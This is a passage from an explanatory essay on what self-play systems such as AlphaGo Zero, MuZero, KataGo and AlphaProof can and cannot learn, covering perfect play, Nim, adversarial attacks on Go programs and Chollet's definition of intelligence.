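The function $h$ turns the observations so far, such as recent board positions, into a collection of numbers called a hidden state. Given a hidden state and an imagined move $a^k$, the function $g$ predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward $r^k$. The function $f$ gives move probabilities and a value estimate, as AlphaZero's network does. The search looks ahead by applying $g$ repeatedly.

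To train these functions, DeepMind took positions from MuZero's own games and followed the next five moves. At each step, training brought the predicted probabilities closer to those from the search, and the predicted values and rewards closer to what happened. The hidden states only had to contain whatever helps with these predictions, and did not have to resemble a board.

The search can no longer check whether imagined moves are legal. But illegal moves never occur in the training games, so the network soon learns to give them very low probabilities. The search can also continue past the end of an imagined game, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same result.

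MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and played slightly better in Go. In Go, its learned model still worked as well as a perfect simulator when it had up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. MuZero also set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari games, although it needed 20 billion frames of experience per game, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed.

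Schrittwieser and colleagues write that MuZero does this without any knowledge of the game rules. That is true of the simulations inside its search, but the games it actually played still had to follow the rules. In board games, MuZero received the following:

- the current position and recent earlier ones, in the same kind of grids that AlphaZero used;
- a list of the legal moves in the current position, though not in the positions it imagined;
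- the new position after each real move, which a correct implementation of the game worked out;
- the end of the game and its result, as −1, 0 or +1.

A person could learn chess in a similar way from a computer that refuses illegal moves and announces the winner. They could do without a rulebook only because the computer enforced the rules. MuZero also benefited from some human knowledge of the games. For chess, the designers extended its input from 8 past positions to 100 so that it could predict draws correctly, since some draws depend on many earlier moves.

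In terms of Marcus's formula, MuZero has less built-in knowledge $k$ than AlphaZero and has to learn more from experience $e$. MuZero kept the tree search and the convolutional network and added a function for predicting the consequences of moves, so the built-in algorithms $a$ did not shrink. Marcus had predicted that a program for both Atari and board games would need a broader set of built-in machinery than a program for only one of them. He was right about the algorithms, but MuZero needed less knowledge of the rules than the board-game programs had.

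One of DeepMind's experiments supports him on the value of search. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers trained a version of MuZero that learned the value of each action directly and never searched. It learned more slowly than standard MuZero and reached a much lower final score.

### The four readings

Marcus's objection and the later programs make it possible to say which of the four readings of "beyond its training experience" AlphaGo Zero supports.

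| Reading | What AlphaGo Zero shows | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond the human examples | Yes, in Go | It trained on no human games, yet won 100–0 against the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. It also beat a network of the same design that had trained on human games. |
| Beyond the designers | Yes at playing Go, no at designing AI | It played far better than the people who built it, including Fan Hui. But they chose its search, its network and its training method, and it had no part in designing a successor. |
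| Beyond the rules | No in the strict sense, yes if working something out counts | The rules, the starting program and its random numbers determined the result. But nobody could have found its moves from the rules without an enormous amount of computation. |
| Beyond the practised situations | Yes for new positions, unknown for unfamiliar kinds of situation | It played well in positions that had never occurred before. But its published matches were all against other strong programs, on the same board and under the same rules. |

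## Do the rules of a fixed game limit what self-play can gain?

AlphaGo Zero played all its published matches under the rules it had trained on. Critics point out that those rules also limit what it could learn. A finite game has a best possible way to play, so improvement must eventually end. They also note that everything the program learns is about that one game, and that Go has features that make self-play work unusually well. The limit may still be very high, though, and some fixed systems of rules have no best possible performance. Self-play can also get stuck long before it reaches the limit.

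### Perfect play as a ceiling

In 1913 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo argued that in chess either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. The same holds for every finite game without chance in which two players take turns and can see everything. Go is finite because its rules forbid repeating a position of the whole board.

The reasoning works backward from the end of the game, which is easiest to see in Nim. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

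- With no counters left, the player to move has lost.
- With one pile left, the player to move takes all of it and wins.
- With two piles of one counter each, the player to move loses, because the only possible move leaves a single pile.
- With a pile of two and a pile of one, the player to move wins by taking one counter from the larger pile.

Continuing like this gives every position an exact value. If $s_a$ is the position after move $a$, then

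$$v(s) = \max_a \left[-v(s_a)\right],$$

where the value of a finished game is its result for the player to move. The sign reverses at each turn, as in AlphaGo Zero's search. A perfect player always chooses a move that achieves this maximum, and nobody can get a better result than $v(s)$ against a perfect opponent.

AlphaGo Zero's games cannot end in a draw, so the exact value of every Go position is either +1 or −1. A value estimate of 0.4 reflects the program's uncertainty about which it is. A program that knew the exact value of every position would have reached the limit set by the rules and would learn nothing more from another game.

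The three-day version of AlphaGo Zero had not reached perfect play. It lost 60 of 100 games to AlphaZero. If each program played each colour 50 times, AlphaGo Zero had the colour that loses under perfect play in at most 50 of those losses. It therefore lost at least ten games that it could have won with perfect play. Nobody knows how far today's strongest programs are from perfect play, because nobody can compute it on the full board.

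### Knowledge of one game

Andrey Kurenkov's essay *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* compares the program to Deep Blue because both were expensive systems that could only play games. He concedes that deep learning and self-play are more general than hand-written chess knowledge and will probably be useful beyond Go. His point about narrowness therefore applies more to the trained network than to the method.

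Even if what the network learns is only about one game, that game can contain other problems. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) describes a chess position that works like a version of Nim, so a perfect chess player would need to know some Nim. On one side of the board, whoever has to move first loses. On the other side, the spare pawn moves behave like piles of three and two counters, from which a player may take one or two at a time. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's method, gave a losing pawn move a prior probability of 50.4 percent and the winning one 20.7 percent. Its search corrected the mistake almost at once.

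### Why Go suits self-play

Kurenkov argues that Go has almost every property that makes a task easy to learn, and that its only real difficulty is the number of possible moves. The properties below are the most important for self-play. One of them, that the game is zero-sum, is not on his list.

| Property | How it helps | A task without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens by chance | The search can work out exactly where a move leads, and luck never decides a game | Backgammon |
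| Both players see everything | The program does not have to guess what its opponent knows | Poker |
| Simulation is cheap | The program can play millions of practice games | Treating patients |
| Scoring is exact | Training never rewards a loss by mistake | Writing a good novel |
| One side's gain is the other's loss | A copy of the program gains only by exploiting its mistakes | Driving in traffic |

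Driving shows why the last property matters. If two copies of a program learn to drive by practising only with each other, both may settle on the left side of the road, never crash and get a perfect score. They would then cause accidents in any country that drives on the right. In Go, by contrast, a perfect strategy guarantees its result whatever the opponent's habits.

Programs have succeeded without some of these properties. Backgammon uses dice, and one of the earliest successes of reinforcement learning was a backgammon program that trained by playing against itself. Pluribus beat professionals at poker, in which players hide their cards. In 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at a somewhat restricted version of Dota 2, a video game in which teams cannot see the whole map. Kurenkov had written the year before that the game was "far beyond our grasp right now". All these games still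 have an exact score and a simulator that can run very many practice matches, so those two properties are probably the hardest to do without.

### Progress and circles

Even in a zero-sum game, a program that keeps beating its earlier versions may not be improving. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock beats the previous version every time without getting any better.

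Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, studied when this happens. They treat a strategy as a complete plan for playing the game and write $f(\pi_i, \pi_j) > 0$ when strategy $\pi_i$ beats strategy $\pi_j$. A game is monotonic if beating is always transitive:

$$f(\pi_i, \pi_j) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ f(\pi_j, \pi_k) > 0 \ \Rightarrow \ f(\pi_i, \pi_k) > 0.$$

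In a monotonic game, a program that beats its previous version also beats every opponent that version could beat, so training against that version alone is enough for steady progress.

Go is far from monotonic. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that it contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, in which each strategy beats the one before and the first beats the last. The proof gives every strategy a number. Each player first signals their strategy's number through the order in which they place stones on their own half of the board. Both players then look up the two numbers in a shared table, and the one it lists as the loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one long cycle. No sensible player would use such a strategy, but the proof shows that the rules of Go don't rule out cycles.

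They hypothesize that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents strength, and width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The middle is wide because there are many ways to play moderately well. Toward the top, differences in style matter less and less.

A small invented game shows what this means for training. It has a weak rock, paper and scissors, which beat one another in the usual way, strong versions of all three, which each beat every weak strategy, and a champion that beats everything. A program that only has to beat its latest version can cycle through the three weak strategies forever. If it has to beat all three at once, it must find a strong strategy or the champion. It can then cycle through the strong strategies in the same way, but if it has to beat all three of those at once, it must find the champion.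 Czarnecki and colleagues proved that training of this kind reaches the top of any game built in such layers, provided the program keeps at least as many old opponents as there are strategies in the widest layer it still has to cross.

Real games do not divide so neatly. To test the idea, the group sampled about 1,000 players for each of several games, mostly by varying how far a search program looked ahead and which random numbers it used. Some of the players tried to lose. The group then found the smallest sets of players that could at least match all the rest, removed them, and repeated the process with the remaining players. These sets were largest at middling strength, as the hypothesis predicts. In simulated training, small populations of opponents cycled in all the ordinary games. With populations above a critical size, almost all the runs reached the strongest players.

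These experiments used a 3 by 3 board for Go. The simulated training always picked the weakest player that could beat the population on average, which makes circling more likely than it would be with a good learning method. That difference may partly explain why AlphaGo Zero, which only ever played its best version so far, improved so smoothly. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest another reason, that search and a suitable network put a program high on the spinning top from early on, where there is less room for circles. Their explanation is plausible but has not been tested independently, because they estimated each program's place on the top from how complicated its training had to be.

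StarCraft II needed more than simple self-play. DeepMind's program AlphaStar trained in a league of different opponents, including some whose only purpose was to find weaknesses in the others. Even in Go, programs that become superhuman through self-play can still lose to some unusual opponents.

### How self-play gets stuck at Nim

Besides circling, self-play can stop improving because the program cannot learn the pattern that good play depends on. This can happen in Nim, even though its perfect strategy takes a few lines to explain.

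The strategy starts by writing the size of each pile in binary, as a sum of fours, twos and ones. For piles of 3, 4 and 5 this gives:

| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row has a 1 wherever a column contains an odd number of ones. This operation is called exclusive-or, written $\oplus$, so $3 \oplus 4 \oplus 5 = 2$. The mathematician Charles Bouton proved in 1901 that the player to move is losing exactly when the result is 0. Here it is 2, so the player to move can win by changing the twos digit of one pile, which leaves every column with an even number of ones. Changing that digit in the pile of 4 or 5 would make the pile larger, which is illegal, so the winning move is to take two counters from the pile of 3, leaving 1, 4 and 5.

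Any move by the opponent changes one pile and makes at least one column odd, and the first player can always make all the columns even again. The columns are all even when the table is empty, so the player who keeps making them even takes the last counter.

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven piles. The piles initially held 1, 3, 5 and so on, up to 13 objects in the seven-pile game. The network was an LSTM, which reads its input one piece at a time. They measured how often the network's value estimate correctly identified a position as won or lost. The last column of the table gives the score a program would get by calling every position a win, which follows from Bouton's rule if all positions are equally likely to be tested.

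| Piles | Possible positions | Value estimates correct | Score for always answering "win" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | About 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50% | 93.6% |

The 90 percent in the smallest game is therefore unimpressive, since only 384 of its 3,840 positions are lost and always answering "won" would also be right 90 percent of the time. With seven piles, the network did much worse than always answering "won" would have. This makes sense if it learned from games in which neither side could find the winning moves, because being in a theoretically won position is then no advantage.

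The network's choice of moves is better evidence. With five piles, it picked winning moves far more often than chance, but with seven it was hardly better than random. Its rating against its own earlier versions stopped rising after about 420 rounds of training.

Two further experiments suggest that the pattern itself caused the trouble. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a lookup table that stored separate numbers for every position in the five-pile game. The table chose moves with about 80 percent accuracy, roughly twice the network's. In the second, they let each player take counters only from their own piles. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds.

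The pattern is hard to learn because seeing only some of the piles doesn't help. Suppose piles can hold up to seven counters and one pile is hidden. Whatever the other piles are, exactly one of the hidden pile's eight possible sizes makes the position lost. Someone who sees all but one pile therefore knows no more about who is winning than someone who sees none. In Go, a strong position in one corner usually makes a win more likely, whatever is happening elsewhere. A network can start from rough clues like this and refine them, but in Nim it has to take every pile into account before its predictions improve at all.

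Self-play makes this worse because early games are full of mistakes, so many positions get the wrong label. When the network guides the search poorly, the search finds few winning moves, and its results make poor training targets. Zhou and Riis give an example with piles of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 counters. The only winning move takes seven counters from the last pile, but the network assigned a probability of 97.4 percent to taking eight. After more than four million simulations, the search had tried the winning move only about nine times, and in training it had just 50 simulations per move.

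### Is the network or the training to blame?

Zhou and Riis attribute the failure to a limit on what generic networks can learn to represent. But a network can carry out the rule. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) sets a network's weights without training, for Nim with three piles of up to seven counters. An exhaustive check confirmed that this network never loses from any of the 448 winning positions.

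Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, proves that a network cannot play perfectly on boards of every size if it has a fixed number of layers and a small, fixed number of active inputs is always enough to switch on any of its units. Such networks cannot determine whether a long string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. Ordinary networks are not restricted in this way, so the theorem does not explain the LSTM's failure.

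Riis also describes ways around the problem, such as showing the network the previous position as well. Suppose a player has just left piles of 1, 4 and 5, where every column is even, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 2. Only one pile has changed, so the new exclusive-or is $5 \oplus 2 = 7$. The player needs a pile that gets smaller when all three of its binary digits flip, so the player reduces the 4 to 3. The network can find this reply without recomputing every column. Riis trained networks on a million examples of such replies with 20 piles. The network given both positions learned to restore the even columns, while the one given only the current position did poorly. But the examples came from a teacher that followed the rule, and Riis does not claim that self-play would discover the same method.

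Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, found a similar gap in two other games. In one of them, Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid together with everything below and to the right of it, and whoever takes the top left square loses. The program played its test games perfectly on square boards, where a simple strategy is to leave two arms of equal length and then copy the opponent's moves. On boards of 9 by 10 and 10 by 11, all 60 test games contained at least one mistake, and showing the network earlier positions did not help.

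Kong and colleagues then kept the same search and self-play but added correct moves from an exact solver to the network's training. The program now played all 60 games perfectly on the 10 by 11 board and 34 of 60 on the other board. This suggests that self-play had not been giving the network good enough targets, since the network learned to play much better once it had the solver's moves. But the program still made mistakes in 6 of 35 randomly chosen positions on the 10 by 11 board.

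In Connect Four, where players try to line up four discs, the original program matched a perfect solver on 78.5 percent of its moves. The first mismatch usually came within the first few moves. The solver ranks faster wins above slower ones, so some moves counted as mistakes may still have been winning.

A program can also get perfect results without understanding most of the game. Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it always gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in every position. They illustrate the difference with a Nim game that starts with one pile of two counters and 100 piles of one. A player who takes the whole pile of two wins, because the remaining moves are all alike and the opponent runs out first. A program could become a champion by memorising that move. To become an expert, it would have to tell whether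 any number of single counters is odd or even.

The Nim experiments were small. The search used at most 100 simulations per move, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 1,600, and ran on eight processors. A seven-pile game has few enough positions that a larger system might memorise them. Zhou and Riis, whose paper appeared in *Machine Learning* in 2026, say that they did not set out to prove that such programs can never master Nim, and that other networks and newer versions of AlphaZero might do better. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) adds that the results do not diminish what self-play achieved in chess and Go. The experiments show that an exact score, a perfect simulator and a zero-sum game are not always enough for self-play to master a game.

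### A limit can be far above human ability

Yudkowsky uses the phrase "bounded, therefore harmless" for the argument that AI will not become dangerously capable because every system has limits. In the MIRI reply, he agrees that even the smartest mind could not expand faster than light and would eventually run out of matter and usable energy. But he argues that having limits does not make something safe, since a supernova's heat is also finite and a fireproof suit would not protect anyone near it.

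The same mistake is possible with Go. Perfect play is a real limit, but it could be only slightly above human play or far above it. AlphaGo Zero showed that there was still a lot of room, even after human players had been improving for centuries. Yudkowsky's reply is a good answer to anyone who argues that progress must be small because a limit exists.

How much a program can gain from self-play depends on the game. Children can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a person who knows Bouton's rule can play Nim perfectly, so no program can surpass them at either. The reply also doesn't address the point about narrowness, because even a program that played Go perfectly would still only know about Go.

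### Games without a last achievement

Mathematics can be set up as a game with fixed rules and no ceiling of this kind. In a proof checker such as Lean, a position is the set of statements still to be proved, and a move is a step of reasoning. The checker rejects any step that breaks the rules, and the player wins when no statements are left to prove.

Zermelo's argument does not apply to proving theorems, because there are infinitely many statements to start from and proofs can be any length. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no procedure can decide, for every statement in logic, whether it has a proof. So no program can calculate in advance how long the shortest proof of a provable statement might be. If one could, a computer could decide whether any statement has a proof by trying every proof up to that length. However good a program becomes, there will be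 theorems it has not proved and has no guaranteed way of proving in a reasonable time.

The rules are still a limit in another sense, since a program can never prove anything that does not follow from the axioms. An endless supply of theorems also does not guarantee endless progress, because a program could keep proving addition facts without learning anything of interest. In Go, the starting position and an equally strong opponent supply useful problems automatically, but in mathematics someone or something has to choose them.

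Most of the problems that DeepMind's AlphaProof trained on came originally from people. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described the program in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (*Nature*, 2025). AlphaProof's network first trained on code and mathematical text, then on proofs that people had written in Lean. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements, often producing several versions of the same problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, using a tree search similar to AlphaZero's, and trained on the proofs that Lean accepted. A bad translation did little harm because it was still a valid problem to practise on.

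For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variations of the problem and trained on those before trying the original again. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest one. A separate DeepMind program solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

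AlphaProof shows that AlphaZero's cycle of search, checking and training can work in mathematics, where there is always more to achieve. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it learned from human text and human proofs. It also did not use self-play in the strict sense, since proving a theorem involves no opponent. Language models that invent their own problems are a step closer to independence.

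## Does the skill carry over to situations the learner has not met?

Self-play trains a program on the positions that its own games reach. Strong players avoid most of the positions that Go allows, so self-play covers a small part of the game, and matches against other strong programs test the same part. To test how well a program plays in other positions, someone has to lead it into them. In 2022, a group of researchers did this by training one program solely to beat another.

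### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called an adversary, to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They used a variant of AlphaZero's method in which the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and learned only from its own moves. In its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary's own network started with random numbers. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. It had no access to the numbers inside KataGo's network, and in the games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

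The first adversary found a loophole. KataGo would pass while a few hopeless enemy stones still stood inside its territory. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and the scoring rules for computer Go gave KataGo nothing for that territory. This worked almost every time against KataGo without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing so early and trained another adversary, which found something more serious. It also beat the ordinary KataGo without the bar:

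| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in its training games. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 simulations per move. With 10 million, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

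Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary plays badly and loses to human amateurs, so its wins against KataGo reveal blind spots in KataGo rather than greater overall skill. Those amateurs would have no chance against KataGo in a normal game, and the three therefore form a circle like rock, paper and scissors. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that such circles become rarer as players get stronger in games like Go. That may be true among strong players, but KataGo was still vulnerable to a weak player with one special strategy.

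According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary first builds a group of stones that KataGo surrounds, then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from outside. If no empty points remain next to the ring, the adversary captures all of it and usually wins the game. KataGo has many chances to save these stones but does not. For most of the game it predicts a win with over 99 percent confidence, often until one move before the capture.

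Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activity on a position containing a closed ring with its activity on one where a single changed stone broke the ring. The activity was similar until the 26th layer, where a few components responded very differently. This suggests the error has a specific location in the network, though it doesn't explain how the network produces it.

At least two other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. The adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, although it had never trained against either and kept predicting the moves KataGo would have made. These win rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should not be able to beat either program.

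A person can also use the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned it by studying the adversary's games. He ranks one level below the top amateur ranking, according to Vice's *A human amateur beat a top Go-playing AI using a simple trick*. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat anyone. Other people have since beaten several more programs in the same way. A person could not have carried the idea from game to game and from program to program if the adversary had found only an exact sequence of moves that confused one network.

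### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began to repair the program by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions in which an encirclement was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that the adversary won again after further training.

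| KataGo network | Simulations per move | Won by an adversary trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The table shows that the repair made the attack harder without stopping it. The newer adversaries still encircled a group, but with a ring of a different size or shape. Because the adversaries trained for different lengths of time, the table doesn't show whether KataGo was getting safer from year to year.

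One adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings. It led KataGo to give up two stones to capture one back, even though the rule against repeating a position forbade that capture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its input marks the moves the rule forbids. The adversary won 91 percent of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations per move, but it won less often when KataGo searched more.

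Tseng and colleagues then tried two repairs of their own. In the first, they trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds in all. The final KataGo could beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but the adversary from the last round still won 42 percent of games against it at 65,536 simulations per move. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5 percent as much computation as the defender, won 81 percent at 512 simulations but only 4 percent at 4,096. All these adversaries used rings. The rings differ only slightly to a person, who would find each about as easy to defend against as the others, but each was apparently a partly new problem for the network.

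For their other repair, the researchers tested Wu's suggestion that the convolutional network was at fault. Such a network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might learn a local test for whether a group is safe that fails for large groups. The researchers therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. The program learned entirely from its own games, so it could not have inherited the weakness from KataGo, and with enough search it played at about the level of top professionals. An adversary still beat it in 78 percent of games, again by encirclement.

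### How self-play could miss a simple rule

The type of network is not the sole cause, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself. Self-play may give a system little incentive to explore, because its only opponent chooses moves exactly as it does.

AlphaGo Zero's training corrects an overestimate of a position when the program reaches that position and then loses. This works only if the opponent exploits the mistake. Suppose a program wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe. In self-play, its opponent is a copy that makes the same error and so doesn't attack the ring. The ring survives, which seems to confirm the rating. The error can persist through millions more games. Random noise in the search will sometimes produce an attacking move, but an encirclement takes many such moves in a row, and the attack gains nothing until the last one.

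This explanation is plausible but unproven. The same researchers do not rule out that the fault lies in deep learning in general. They also suggest that other ways of training against opponents, such as keeping a varied population of players, might do better, though nobody has yet tried them on Go at this strength. They also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

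KataGo has not learned the simple rule that a ring of stones, like any other group, dies if it has no empty point next to it. The network always had enough information to learn this, but the rule never mattered in its earlier practice, and later practice taught it only about particular rings. In Nim, too, good results in ordinary positions did not mean that the general rule had been learned.

People have blind spots too, and nobody can look for them by training an opponent on a million games against a professional who never changes. But anyone who has lost a large ring once can see what happened and watch for it in the next game, and Tseng and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a novice how to defend. KataGo's network does not change during play, and when its developer retrained it on examples, what it learned carried over poorly to slightly different ones.

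### Where matters stood in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed these exploits among the known imperfections of programs trained in AlphaZero's way. It also noted that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders, the zigzag chases that beginners learn early. KataGo adopted transformer networks in 2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, said in its announcement *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that they misread complicated fights less often. It is unclear whether they handle encirclement better, and the earlier experiment with a transformer gives little reason to expect the new design alone to fix that weakness.

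A match in July 2026 helps show how strong KataGo is when its opponent does not exploit this blind spot. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat the program 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). The handicap is worth about 18 points, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, and KataGo was limited to 20 seconds per move. Many experts had thought Shin would do well to win even one game. The two newspapers describe careful territorial play and one well-timed fight in the centre, with no encirclement trick. Shin therefore needed a two-stone advantage in normal play, while a strong amateur using the trick had been able to give KataGo nine stones and still win. The program had changed in the years between, and three games are not many, but those differences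 alone cannot explain so large a contrast.

Shin remarked that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. One would expect this from self-play, because the program has learned how likely it is to win against an opponent as good as itself, and such an opponent would refute a reckless move. A human professional giving a handicap would instead set traps that a weaker player might fall into.

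### Other boards and other rules

All these positions were legal under the rules KataGo had practised. A harder test would change the rules. Brenden Lake and colleagues pointed out in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) that a person who knows Go can adapt at once to a variant, such as a board of a different size or shape. They proposed such variants as a challenge for Go programs.

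AlphaGo Zero cannot suggest moves on a larger board, because its network's 362 outputs cover only the standard board and passing. KataGo's network can accept boards of many sizes, and its normal training covers a range of them up to 19 by 19. The release notes collected under KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) include a warning from April 2025 that the standard networks play "extremely poorly and nonsensically" on boards well above 25 by 25. For these boards, the notes recommend another network that has had extra training on huge boards. The wording implies that the standard networks can cope with boards a little larger than those they trained on, but not with much larger ones.

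Specialised training also helps on a small board that the standard networks have already trained on. Another release, KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, trained for several months only on 9 by 9 games and plays much better on that board than the standard networks do.

These are a developer's remarks to his users, not controlled experiments, and nobody has measured how well people would play Go on a 40 by 40 board. A person would probably be slow and make many errors, since distant battles would affect one another in unfamiliar ways. But people who understand why stones live or die do not start playing nonsense when the board changes size.

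There is less evidence about altered rules on the same board. In 2020, DeepMind worked with the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik on nine altered versions of chess, such as one without castling, and trained AlphaZero from scratch on each. This shows how general the method is, but it doesn't test whether a network trained on one version can play another.

A large change to the game would probably damage AlphaGo Zero's play. Suppose the aim of Go became to finish with fewer points, as in the give-away checkers that Samuel described. Someone could easily put the new scoring rule into AlphaGo Zero's simulator, but most of its simulations rely on the network's value estimate, which would still favour territory. The new rule would affect only the few simulations that reached a finished game, so the program would play to win under the old rules until very late. A human player would change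 plans on hearing the new aim. AlphaGo Zero could presumably master the new game as thoroughly as the old by retraining on another few million games.

### Skill that prior knowledge and practice can buy

Chollet objects to the need for another few million games. In his 2017 essay he argued that a Go program is merely specialised in Go. Two years later, *On the Measure of Intelligence* turned this complaint into a definition of intelligence. Developers can give a system skill through built-in knowledge as well as through unlimited practice, so one can learn little about a system from a high score without also knowing what went into it.

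One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 after training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Yet when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. The program had also learned only a small fraction of the game's characters, so it could not play the full version.

Chollet sorts systems by how far their abilities extend beyond what they have practised:

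| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Situations without any uncertainty | A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possibility |
| Local | New cases of a familiar kind, after dense practice on one task | An image classifier |
| Broad | Situations its makers did not foresee, across a wide group of related tasks | A car that can drive itself anywhere |
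| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | A human being |

KataGo's local generalisation is extraordinary, since it plays superbly in countless positions it has never met. The encirclements show the limit of this ability. They defeated KataGo with positions that its practice had hardly ever produced, though the task and the rules were the same.

He then defines the intelligence of a system as its skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks, with respect to prior knowledge, experience and generalisation difficulty. For one task and one course of training, the core of his formula is

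$$\theta \cdot \frac{GD}{P + E}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the level of skill the system reaches. $P$ measures how much of a solution the system already contained at the start, and $E$ measures how much new, relevant information it received in training. The complete formula averages this over possible courses of training and over all the tasks in the range, weighting each task by how much it matters.

$GD$, the generalisation difficulty, depends on how different the test is from the training:

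$$GD = \frac{K(\text{test} \mid \text{training})}{K(\text{test})}.$$

The denominator is the length of the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the test. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that does so when given the best short solution to the training situations. $GD$ is close to 0 if the training solution also passes the test, because almost nothing has to be added, and close to 1 if the training solution doesn't help.

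As an example with invented numbers, suppose two learners reach the same skill, $\theta = 1$, on a task with $GD = 0.5$, and both begin with $P = 0.1$. One needs experience of 0.4 and scores $0.5/0.5 = 1$. The other needs 2.4 and scores $0.5/2.5 = 0.2$. Experience can add up to more than 1 because information that a learner fails to absorb counts again when the lesson is repeated.

The definition helps explain why KataGo's repair seems unimpressive. It took a great many examples of rings, and the resulting defence failed on other rings. But applied literally, the definition underrates Go programs, because $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores running time. The short brute-force program that solves every training position also plays perfectly in any test under the same rules, so $GD$ is almost zero, and a Go program could get almost no credit for its play, however quickly it learned.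 Chollet leaves computing time out of the main formula, though he mentions that a variant could include it.

Nobody can calculate $K$ in general either. Chollet therefore offered a practical substitute, a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count, to keep prior knowledge roughly equal for people and machines. Every puzzle has its own rule, so practising on some should not reveal the rules of the others.

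### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, which runs the test, released a third version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to act to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions this takes, because a player can get through many of the games by trying everything. People can solve all the games. The human comparison comes from about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles.

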